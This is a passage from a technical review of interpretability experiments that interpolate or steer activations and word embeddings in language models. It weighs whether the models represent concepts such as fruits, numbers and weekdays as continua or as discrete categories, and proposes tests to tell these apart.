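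The effect depends on how the network learns. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested two methods that train without labels. One produced expansion near the boundaries that a simple classifier later drew between the classes, while the other, SimCLR, showed no clear pattern. They suspect this is because SimCLR normalizes its representations, which may make their distance measure unsuitable.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) also reports that noise in the inputs smooths the stretching and makes the network's answers less certain. If language models behave similarly, their boundaries should be wider where the next word is harder to predict from the text.

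These experiments blended inputs and measured expansion in every direction, whereas Shinkle and Heimersheim mixed activations along a single path. The two sets of results are similar, which suggests but doesn't establish that plateau boundaries in language models are decision boundaries.

### Moving unusual activations back

Later layers might also correct any activation that looks unusual, whichever features it contains. Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence for this in the lengths of activations. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance shrank at many layers. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth rate approached that of real ones.

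This fits the idea that the network moves mixed activations towards the region where real activations lie. But two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart, so measuring the distance to the nearest real activations would be a more direct test. This kind of correction also can't fully explain a step between two real prompts. It explains why the network moves a mixture out of the empty region between the two prompts' activations, but not why that region is empty.

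### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict plateaus around real activations, so finding more plateaus won't decide between them. Three experiments would be more informative.

| Experiment | If noise suppression is the cause | If stretching at decision boundaries is the cause | If saturation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train small networks on the same task with too few dimensions for their features, then with enough | Plateaus weaken when there is enough room | Plateaus remain | Plateaus remain |
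| Interpolate between prompts that differ in meaning but have the same likely next word | A boundary appears | Little or no boundary | The result depends mainly on the distance between the activations |
| Shuffle the trained weights within each matrix | Plateaus disappear | Plateaus disappear | Plateaus remain |

In a result relevant to the first experiment, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found magnification in a network with 250 hidden units and only two input coordinates, so stretching doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. That doesn't rule out noise suppression in language models, which may have far more features to represent. Layers could also do both, pulling activations together near the endpoints and pushing them apart at the boundary.

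## Mixing word embeddings: intermediate answers and the effect of training

The earliest place to interpolate is the network's input. A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Mixing the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" gives a vector that is not the embedding of any word, and the experimenter can put it into a question in place of a word.

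Mixing at the word embeddings has two practical advantages. First, no layer has run yet, so the other positions contain no information about A's word, and the runs at α = 0 and α = 1 exactly match the model's ordinary runs on the two questions. Second, the same mixture can be inserted into many different questions, which gives several read-outs for one path. The main restriction is that both words must have the same number of tokens.

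### Between apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tried this on six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they asked Llama 3 whether the mixture was red, the answer moved smoothly from "yes" at the apple end to "no" at the banana end. When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was "yes" along the whole path. When the model completed a sentence about the mixture's most common color, its top answer near the middle was "green", which was not the top answer for either word. The same happened in Gemma and Mistral, and partly in Gemma 2.

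Mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" gave similar results. The models always classified them as animals, but their answers about whether the mixtures meow depended on the position along the path.

Marro and colleagues also mixed logical operators, such as AND with OR, and described the results as "fuzzy" operators with truth values between true and false. AND and OR disagree only when exactly one of two statements is true, so mixing them should change the answer only in that case. But the models often got even the unmixed operators wrong, so an intermediate probability may just reflect uncertainty in the model's predictions about what the operator does.

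In a second kind of experiment, Marro and colleagues changed how long a token "lasts" by scaling down the attention it receives and moving the positions closer together. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened the four tokens, the model's top answer passed through 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across 200 such tasks, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if shortening had no effect. A model that counts repeated words by the total attention they receive would behave this way. The results are evidence for a graded count, but the experiment did not interpolate between two words.

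### How gradual the curves are

In a larger test of word mixtures, they asked four yes-or-no questions about each of 50 pairs of related words. One question concerned a property of both words, two concerned a property of only one, and one concerned a property of neither. They interpolated in 40 steps and divided each curve's steepest slope by the curve's total range.

The average steepness was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 in Llama 3 to 9.3 in Phi-3. A straight line would give 1. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 6.2, the answer goes from 10 to 90 percent of its total change within about 18 percent of the path. Such a curve is slightly steeper than the probability curve for a logit difference that rises steadily from −10 to 10. The measured curves are smooth in that they have no visible breaks, but many are far from proportional to α.

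The average may exaggerate the steepness, because half the questions should have the same answer for both words. For those questions, the probability should change little, so dividing by its small range magnifies small fluctuations. A curve that rises and falls back to its starting value also has a normalized slope of at least 2, however gradual the change.

Comparing the models is difficult too, because they split words into tokens differently. Only 34 percent of the questions were usable for Llama 2 and Phi-3, the two models with the steepest curves, compared with 84 percent for the two Gemma models. Averages for each type of question, using only the pairs that all six models can process, would be easier to interpret.

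### Where "green" could come from

A smooth curve is weak evidence about what a model has learned, because nearly all the operations in these networks are continuous. The color result is more informative, because "green" could not have become the top answer in the middle if Llama 3 had treated every mixture as either apples or bananas. For at least part of the path, the mixture has an effect that neither word has alone.

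Marro and colleagues conclude that the models know of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that both apples and bananas can be green. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, gives a formula that shows how this could work. Suppose the logits for the mixture lie on a straight line between the logits for the two words. The probability of each answer is then proportional to

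p_A^(1−α) × p_B^α,

where p_A and p_B are its probabilities for the two words. This is a geometric average, which favors answers that are reasonably likely for both words over answers that are very likely for only one. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect halfway along the path.

| Answer | Apples | Bananas | Ordinary average | Geometric average, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
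| Red | 70% | 2% | 36% | 23% |
| Green | 28% | 28% | 28% | 54% |
| Yellow | 2% | 70% | 36% | 23% |

In this example, "green" is the top answer from α = 0.26 to α = 0.74, even though every logit changes linearly with α. A third answer can therefore appear without any representation of a third fruit.

Another check by Marro and colleagues fits this explanation. When they asked the models to repeat the mixed word, only tokens related to apples and bananas received much probability. They take this as evidence that the mixture doesn't match an existing word, but it isn't evidence that the models treat the mixture as a new fruit. A better test would compare the measured probability of "green" with the geometric average of its probabilities at the endpoints, since only the excess over that average would need further explanation.

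In 20.8 percent of the usable questions, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its two endpoint values. Marro and colleagues argue that simple interpolation can't explain this, which is true if the model averages probabilities but not if it averages logits, and so takes a geometric average of the probabilities. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 60 percent for both words, and the other 40 percent goes to a different alternative for each word, then averaging the logits makes both alternatives nearly vanish halfway along the path and raises "yes" to almost 100 percent.

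Abrupt changes can also produce a third answer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes mixing the vectors of whole sentences in SONAR, a system that converts sentences into vectors and back. One path led from "I like to run in the park" to "I like to walk in the library". The result was still the first sentence a quarter of the way along, and it was the second sentence at three quarters. Halfway, it was "I like to walk in the park". This third sentence appeared because the verb and the place switched separately, with the verb first.

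### An abrupt result at the same site

Backour also mixed embeddings at the input but found mostly abrupt changes. In one test, he combined the embeddings of three things with different colors, such as blood, grass and sky, giving half the weight to the first and a quarter to each of the others. He asked the model what color the mixture was. A faithful mixture would make the answer 50 percent red, but the answer was 99.5 percent red on average across six such triples and ten wordings of the question.

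His main experiment used 1,000 questions with pairs of contrasting words, such as whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. At several layers, he measured how far the later activation h had moved along the line between its two endpoint values:

⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / |h(1) − h(0)|².

This equals α if the network preserves the mixture exactly. He converted the average deviation from α into a score that is 1 for exact preservation and 0 for a sudden switch at the midpoint. For comparison, he computed the same score for five untrained networks with each model's architecture.

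| Model | Final-layer score, trained | Final-layer score, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The untrained scores are below 1, so the architecture alone distorts the mixture somewhat. In Backour's models, training made the response to a mixture much less proportional, especially in the larger models. This counts against the claim by Marro and colleagues that language models *learn* to be continuous, since continuity comes with the architecture.

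The score measures movement only along the line between the endpoints, so an activation far from that line can still count as a faithful mixture. In Qwen3.5-4B the score fell steadily with depth, while in Gemma 4 E4B it was lowest a quarter of the way through the network, at 0.39, and then partly recovered.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found a similar effect in models that reason with mixtures. In this method, called soft thinking, the model receives the average embedding of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. In QwQ-32B, the prediction after such a mixture was nearly the same as after the most likely token alone. This is expected when that token already had most of the weight, so their test with fixed weights of 60 and 40 percent is stronger evidence. Likely continuations of both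 tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, but those of the 60 percent token dominated in later layers.

### Why word mixtures and prompt mixtures differ

The gradual change from apples to bananas also differs from the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found between dissimilar prompts. Backour's experiment helps narrow down why, because it resembles the apple–banana experiment in some ways and the prompt experiment in others.

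| | "apples" to "bananas" | "…was very" to "…was in" | "lava" to "fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Input, inside the question | After the first layer, last position | Input, inside the question |
| Endpoints | Two fruits with many shared properties | Words with different grammar and continuations | Words with opposite answers |
| Read-out | Probabilities of the answers | Distance between final activations; logit difference | Position of later activations between the endpoints |
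| Result | Gradual change, sometimes a third answer | Two plateaus with a jump | Steps that sharpen with depth |

Mixing at the input is unlikely to explain the smoother change. A mixture made at the input passes through one more layer than one made after the first layer, which should make the change slightly sharper. Backour also mixed embeddings inside a question and still found abrupt changes.

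The similarity of the endpoints is the best candidate explanation. Apples and bananas have much in common, and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight curves between similar prompts. Backour instead chose words with contrasting answers. But none of the three experiments kept the distance between endpoints constant, so distance alone could be the cause, as it could be for the similar prompts.

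The read-out could account for part of the contrast, because a probability curve is gentler when the model is less confident at the endpoints. Backour kept only questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 50 percent at both ends, while Marro and colleagues kept questions with debatable answers. Marro and colleagues didn't report logit differences or distances between later activations, so we don't know whether the apple–banana path would look gradual in those measurements.

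Backour's models are also newer, and his largest ones have more parameters than any that Marro and colleagues tested. Size alone can't explain the contrast, because his 4-billion-parameter model had a low score and is smaller than Llama 3 8B. The model family can't explain it either, because Janiak and colleagues saw jumps in Llama models as well.

Comparing the apple–banana and lava–fridge mixtures directly would take little work. One could put both into the same model and record probabilities, logit differences and later activations for each. Using several fruit pairs and several contrasting pairs, matched for the distance between embeddings, would separate the effect of distance from the effect of similarity in meaning.

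### How the path changes during training

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, followed a path between embeddings throughout training, which covers the stages of training that a comparison of trained and untrained networks leaves out. They invented a language of 250 words in five classes of 50, labeled M, N, P, Q and U. An N word always follows an M word, a Q word always follows a P word, and U words are filler.

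The data consisted of 10,000 five-word sequences. Each of the 5,000 possible MN and PQ pairs appeared exactly once, and the researchers used 80 percent of the sequences for training. A model could therefore predict the held-out pairs only by learning which class follows which.

At each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, they averaged the embeddings of the 50 words in class M to get the center of that class, and did the same for class P. They took 200 evenly spaced points on the line between the two centers and inserted each into 128 contexts. For each insertion, they measured the total probability the model gave to all N words as the next word, and the same total for all Q words.

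| Layers | Numbers per embedding | When the structure formed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Smooth gradient by iteration 550, stronger boundary by 750–1,000 | Stable until training ended at 5,000 |
| 4 | 32 | Smooth gradient by 400, strong by 700 | Faded during 500,000 iterations but didn't vanish |
| 4 | 128 | Present by 300 | Weaker by 76,000, later gone |

At the start of training, the smallest model showed no preference for N or Q anywhere on the path. It then began to predict N near the M center and Q near the P center, with a smooth change between them. Later the boundary became stronger and the change more categorical. A claim about how a network represents two conditions may therefore hold for only part of its training.

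In the largest model, this structure eventually disappeared. Even at the M center, the model gave N words very little probability. It still predicted the correct class much better after real M and P words, although that ability had also declined. Across three random seeds, the loss was less complete in some runs than in others. Wang and colleagues report total destruction in the first run in their main text, but in the appendix they describe the later response across all three as "weaker and more fragmented".

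They attribute the loss to memorization. Early training shapes the whole embedding space, including the regions between words. Later training changes only the area immediately around each word, and the regions between words stop having any reliable meaning.

The class centers may also have become poor endpoints. Averaging 50 embeddings keeps the part they share and mostly cancels their individual parts. If the two parts are equally long and the individual parts point in unrelated directions, each word lies about 44 degrees from its class center. If memorization makes the individual parts five times as long as the shared part, the angle grows to about 76 degrees. The center then resembles none of the words it averages, and the model may fail there even if it still represents the class. Interpolating between one real M word and one real P word would avoid this problem, because both endpoints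 are inputs the model has learned.

The conditions for this late stage were also extreme. With 8,000 training sequences and 64 per iteration, one pass through the data takes 125 iterations. In the largest model, the structure appeared within three passes and had weakened after about 600, and training ran for 4,000. The researchers also turned off dropout and weight decay, which are commonly used to discourage memorization. Large language models usually see most of their training text far fewer times, so they may never reach this stage.

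### When the middle has no meaning

The largest model shows that interpolation can have a third outcome besides a continuum or two categories, in which the points between the endpoints have no meaning for the network. In that case, the network's output at those points depends on how it happens to handle unfamiliar vectors, so the shape of the response curve reveals little about the two conditions.

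Some read-outs hide this outcome. Wang and colleagues plot how ln P(N) − ln P(Q) changes during training. Like any logit difference, this ignores all other answers, so it is 0 whether N and Q each have a probability of 50 percent or 1 percent. Plotting the sum P(N) + P(Q) as well separates the two cases, because the sum is 100 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second.

Asking whether the apple–banana mixture is a fruit has a similar use. The answer is "yes" for both words, so the question can't distinguish a continuum from two categories. But a constant "yes" suggests that the intermediate embeddings are still meaningful to the model, provided it wouldn't say "yes" about any unfamiliar vector. The questions about properties that neither word has could test this, but Marro and colleagues didn't report their results separately.

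Definitions can show more directly that a point between two words is meaningless. *Mapping the semantic void II* describes prompting GPT-J, an older language model, to define points between ten unrelated words. The theme of the definition usually changed about halfway. On the path from "radio" to "laundry", it went from broadcasting to a place for buying and selling things, then to a place for washing clothes. Between some pairs, the definition suited neither word. One point between "Laos" and "purple" was defined as a person proud of being rich. The experiment always used GPT-J's most likely next token, so the sudden changes of theme are weak evidence of sudden changes inside the model. The irrelevant definitions are harder to dismiss.

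The irrelevant definitions may arise partly because a straight path between two words moves towards the average of all embeddings. "Radio" and "laundry" were 1.03 and 1.07 units from that average, but their midpoint was only 0.75 units away, which means that the two words lie almost at right angles as seen from the average. GPT-J defined the average itself as "a person who is not a member of a group", and similar phrases about people and groups appeared between several pairs of words. However, moving closer to the average isn't enough to produce irrelevant definitions. When "broccoli" was moved straight towards the average, GPT-J's definitions still described a vegetable at a distance of 0.53. Following an arc around the average from one word to the other would show whether the irrelevant definitions remain when the distance stays nearly constant.

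## Checking the answer with other evidence

The main objection to the test is that every activation between the endpoints of an interpolation path is artificial. If no real input produces activations like these, the response curve may show how the network handles strange activations rather than how it represents the two conditions.

### Why strange activations can mislead

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common ways of altering activations in language models, one of which adds the average difference between two conditions. All three produced activations that differed from real ones by more than real ones differ from each other. This can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but they call it "pernicious" if it switches on a hidden pathway, such as a neuron that is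 inactive for all real inputs but changes the output when an intervention activates it.

Their example is a tiny network that sums the outputs of three threshold units and answers "A" if the total is positive. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Real A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and real B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the average difference between A and B to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network answers "A" for this activation, but only because the third unit is active, which never happens for a real A.

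Interpolating between two recorded activations is safer than adding a vector, because the input to each threshold unit in the next layer changes linearly along the path. A unit that is below its threshold at both ends stays below it in between, so no mixture of a real A and a real B can activate the third unit in this example.

The guarantee fails after one more layer. Suppose one unit outputs max(0, 1 − 2α) and another outputs max(0, 2α − 1). A unit in the next layer that computes max(0, 0.5 − their sum) outputs zero at both endpoints but is active between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. If it raises the score for B, the response curve has a bump caused by a unit that neither condition activates. Normalization can also break the guarantee, because it scales up mixed activations that linear interpolation has shortened.

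Interpolation is usually defended on the grounds that the layers after the site process mixtures with the same weights as real activations. A boundary at α = 0.6 therefore shows how those layers divide the space, and it helps predict the effect of steering at a given strength. But if all real inputs land near one endpoint or the other, a boundary at 0.4 or a straight ramp would have worked just as well for them. The curve then describes what the network would do with an intermediate state, not how it represents the inputs it receives.

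### Measuring how unusual the midpoints are

Grant and colleagues list four measures that also work for mixtures, but each has a weakness for testing whether a midpoint falls in a gap.

| Measure | What it computes | Weakness for midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | The least average movement needed to turn one set of activations into another | Describes a whole set of midpoints, not a single one |
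| Local PCA distance | Distance from a flat surface fitted to neighboring real activations | The surface extends beyond the data, so it may cross the gap |
| Local reconstruction error | The error left after rebuilding the midpoint as a weighted sum of its neighbors | Exactly zero if both endpoints are among the neighbors |
| Kernel density | How crowded the region is with real activations | Depends heavily on a smoothing width, especially in many dimensions |

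The comparison set therefore has to exclude the endpoints. Computing the same measure for real activations that are also excluded gives a baseline. The distance to the nearest real activation is also useful because it doesn't treat an empty region between two clusters as part of a surface.

Even this distance can be misleading, because averaging two activations cancels some of their individual variation. Suppose each activation is the center of its condition plus unrelated variation of length s, and the two centers are D apart. Two activations from the same condition are typically √2 × s apart, while a midpoint between the conditions is typically √(D²/4 + 1.5s²) from a real activation. If D is less than 1.41s, the midpoint is closer to real activations than two activations from the same condition are to each other, so it looks typical even though it has less individual variation than a real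 activation.

A small distance from real activations also doesn't show that the network is responding normally. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Among interventions that produced the intended answer, they used nearest-neighbor and local PCA distances to detect those that relied on a planted pathway. The AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the interventions that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to real activations than the others.

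Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping later neurons within the range seen in real runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

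In unmodified models, almost no successful swaps or average-difference pushes depended on neurons outside their normal range. This supports results at α = 1 more than results in the middle of the path, because Liu and Chen counted only interventions that changed the answer. Their check also caught at most 2.6 percent of the successes that relied on planted pathways of the second kind. For an interpolation test, one could redraw the curve with every later neuron limited to the range it covers in real runs of either condition. If the shape changes, out-of-range neurons contributed to the original shape.

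### Using real intermediate inputs

Where the conditions allow it, the best check is to replace the mixtures with activations from real intermediate inputs. Cacioli did this with numbers, which have real values between any two endpoints. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and recorded the activations in six language models. He averaged each number's activations over four sentences, then measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers.

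He compared these distances with the evenly graded and stretched patterns. For the evenly graded pattern, he used the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. For the stretched pattern, he added 1 to that difference when one number had one digit and the other had two. He scored each pattern by its rank correlation with the measured distances. The table shows how much higher the correlation was for the stretched pattern, averaged over the middle layers.

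| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Control at 150 | Hot/cold | Names the digit category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 | Yes, switches at 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 | Yes, switches at 11–12 |
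| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 | No |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 | Test uninformative |

The bonus improved the fit at every middle layer of every model, for both boundaries. At a control position of 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, it made the fit worse in all six.

The advantage at 10 is small, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it is hardly larger than at the control position of 150. The comparison also can't establish how large the stretch is, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. The largest logarithmic distance within a category is 0.81, between 4 and 9, while the smallest distance across the boundary is 1.11 once the bonus is added. The stretched pattern therefore predicts that every pair across the boundary is farther apart than every pair on the same side, and any bonus above about 0.71 would produce the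 same order.

Comparing the distances between neighboring numbers is simpler and more persuasive. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighboring numbers, while the same ratio at 15 was 0.92 to 1.07. All the numbers remained distinct, so this is a stretched continuum rather than a collapse into two clusters.

The much larger advantage at 100 may be partly due to the choice of numbers. They ran from 70 to 130, less than a factor of two, so logarithmic distance had little variation to explain.

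Cacioli attributes the stretching to the written form of the numbers, not to knowledge of a category. For temperatures from −20 to 100°C, adding a bonus at the boundary between "cold" and "hot", about 22°C, made the fit worse in all six models. But people disagree about where "hot" begins, and the changes in written form at 0 and 10 could hide a weaker effect at 22.

In a cleaner comparison, Cacioli replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" and told the models their order. The bonus then helped by only 0.004 to 0.017. Llama reads both "9" and "10" as single tokens, so the stretching doesn't require a change in the number of tokens.

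Four of the six models showed stretching without being able to name the category, which Cacioli interprets as categorical structure without explicit knowledge of it. Two of the four give little support for this interpretation. Cacioli considers the naming test uninformative for the base model, which wasn't trained to answer such questions. Phi may have failed the test because it couldn't handle the question format, since it was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger, after he corrected for a preference for the first or second option. The other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral, compared numbers almost perfectly but didn't switch categories at 10.

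Cacioli also tested whether the category boundary affects the model's behavior. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, he found the direction that best separates one-digit from two-digit numbers at each layer and pushed activations along it while the model compared two numbers. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 and 0.24 at layer 8, but by only 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23, near where the geometry was clearest. He concludes that the layer with the clearest geometry isn't where the model does the computation.

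The size of the pushes could also explain the result. Cacioli scaled each push by the length of the classifier's weight vector. A linear classifier needs smaller weights when the categories are farther apart, so this rule tends to give the weakest push where the separation is greatest. Random pushes of the same length also had less effect in later layers. Making each push a fixed share of the distance between the categories would remove the problem.

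An experimenter can also place the activations of real intermediate inputs on an interpolation path, with the projection Backour used to measure how far a later activation had moved between its endpoints. Suppose the endpoints are 4 and 20, and the activation for 12 falls at α = 0.6. The experimenter can then compare the output for the mixture at 0.6 with the output for the real 12. If the outputs agree for all the numbers in between, the mixtures are good substitutes for real activations. If the mixtures produce a step and the real numbers don't, the step came from mixtures that lie outside the distribution of real activations.

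### Steering by degrees

If no natural intermediate inputs exist, researchers can steer the model with increasing strength and see whether its answers change in order. Steered activations are also artificial, so this check is less independent of the interpolation test than a check with real inputs.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) applied steering to scalar implicatures, such as the inference from "some" to "not all". People make this inference readily but rarely infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho tested four language models on 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words. The steering direction ran from sentences such as "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun" to "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun", and Cho added it to the activation for "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun".

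Steering every pair with the same strength erased the original differences between pairs. The rank correlation between their preferences before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho steered more strongly on pairs for which people draw the inference more readily, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity to the inference.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the experimenter supplied the grades. The pushes were also weaker on average, which alone could preserve more of the original order. Shuffling the grades between word pairs would separate the effect of the grading from the effect of weaker pushes.

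The read-out is a more basic problem. Cho added the direction to recorded activations and checked whether the result was more similar to the "not all" sentence or the "all" sentence, without putting it back into the model. The comparison depends on the sign of

(h + αv) · (P/|P| − L/|L|),

where h is the original activation, v the direction, and P and L the activations for the "not all" and "all" sentences. This expression is linear in α, so each item's switching point follows from the recorded activations by arithmetic. As with a site that has only linear layers after it, the result can't show whether the model itself responds gradually.

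In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions in Llama 2's activations that predict a person's birth year, a town's population and four other properties. They pushed the activations along these directions, let the model continue, and recorded its answers. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, the model's answer went through 1880, 1882, 1902, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012 as the push along one of the birth-year directions changed from strongly negative to strongly positive.

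These intermediate years are good evidence of something more graded than a switch between "early" and "late". Heinzerling and Inui also report an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the strength of the push and the birth year, but this is less informative. Rank correlation measures whether the answers stay in order, not how evenly they change, so a single abrupt switch halfway along the range would score 0.87.

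In Heinzerling and Inui's example of the German town of Zittau, the first step upward changed the model's population answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps changed it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. The correlation was still 0.98. They suggest that the model tends to output common figures, such as the populations of China and the world, and they describe the representation as ordered but not linear.

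The directions also affected properties other than the targeted one. Pushing activations along a birth-year direction changed the model's answers about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this makes sense, since people born later usually die later. But across all properties in the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.58 for untargeted properties, compared with 0.85 for targeted ones. Part of what looks like a birth-year scale may therefore be a general scale from small to large numbers.

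### Following a curved path

Interpolating along a straight line is a poor choice when real activations lie on a curve. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

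Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighboring days are then 51.4 degrees and 0.87 units apart. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the center. The nearest days are Wednesday and Thursday, each 0.81 away, so the midpoint is almost as far from Wednesday as Tuesday is.

In a real network, each day also has a component of its own, outside the plane of the circle. The mixture contains half of Tuesday's component and half of Friday's, but none of Wednesday's. If these components are mutually perpendicular and longer than 0.55, every point on the straight line is closer to Tuesday or Friday than to either day in between. If the network's output were the nearest day, it would then switch directly from Tuesday to Friday.

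Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. If s(u) is the activation at position u on this curve, their path is

s((1 − α)u_A + αu_B),

which interpolates the position on the curve instead of the activation itself. (Slerp is the special case in which the curve is an arc around the origin.)

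Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbors along the straight path. Outputs along the curve also stayed closer to those of ordinary runs, at an average distance of 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the straight path. Results were similar for months, letters and ages.

So a jump on a straight path can result from the choice of path alone. But the curve was built to pass through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so the model would be expected to name those days along the way. Naming the days in order doesn't show whether the model changes gradually *between* Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where few layers remained to sharpen the change.

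In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested activations between the days by moving in equal steps around the same kind of curve, using sentences such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train." When they intervened at layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly. When they intervened at layer 2, it changed little near each day and quickly between days, and this contrast grew from layer to layer. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel, so the uneven change in output didn't depend on following the circle exactly.

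Removing the seven day names from the model's possible outputs weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that the pattern doesn't only reflect the model having a separate word for each day.

Gupta and colleagues next looked for real inputs whose activations would fall between those of neighboring days. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early time of day moves the activation towards the previous day and a late time moves it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

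Moving the activations along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train. A shift of equal size along the part of the late–early difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day mostly outside the circle.

Sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mainly moved activations along the spokes. Activations from nearly 50,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters with little between them. This evidence from real inputs agrees with the steps in the response, and together they make a good case for seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

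Weekdays are an unusual test, though, because there is no day halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a continuous quantity, the position of a car driving in a valley. They trained a network to predict video frames of the car, and its activations for the car's position formed a curve. Along a straight line between the activations for two positions, the decoded image showed a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Since the car does pass through those positions in real videos, this is much better evidence of a curved continuum than the sequence of weekdays.

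*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result for numerical predictions. Steering in a straight line from predictions centered on 300 to predictions centered on 700 made the predictions around 500 too spread out, while steering along the curve kept their spread normal.

Fitting a curve usually requires knowing which inputs belong together and in what order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by learning the shape from the activations and calculating the shortest path that follows it. But no method can recover a curve across a region with no data. If the data include only spoken and imagined speech, for instance, any curve between the two clusters is a guess, and a smooth result along it is no better evidence than a smooth result along a straight line.

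### Combining the results

The readings below assume that the step or ramp has already passed the checks on the grid, the site, the read-out and the controls.

| Straight-path interpolation | Real intermediate inputs | Further check | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Evenly spaced between the endpoints | Real inputs and mixtures at the same α give similar outputs | Even continuum |
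| Ramp | Spread out near a boundary | Interpolating at an earlier site gives an S-shape | Stretched continuum, with the stretching done before the site |
| Ramp | None exist | Midpoints are far from real activations | The later layers can respond gradually, but this may never matter for real inputs |
| Step | Fall into separate clusters, with few between them | A curved path through the clusters also gives steps | Discrete categories |
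| Step | Fill the range, with extra distance at the boundary | Neighboring inputs on the same side stay distinct in later layers | Stretched continuum |
| Step | Fill the range along a curve | The curved path gives a ramp | Curved continuum; the straight path caused the step |
| Step | Fill the range evenly, and outputs change gradually | Limiting later neurons to their normal range removes the step | The step is a response to unusual activations |
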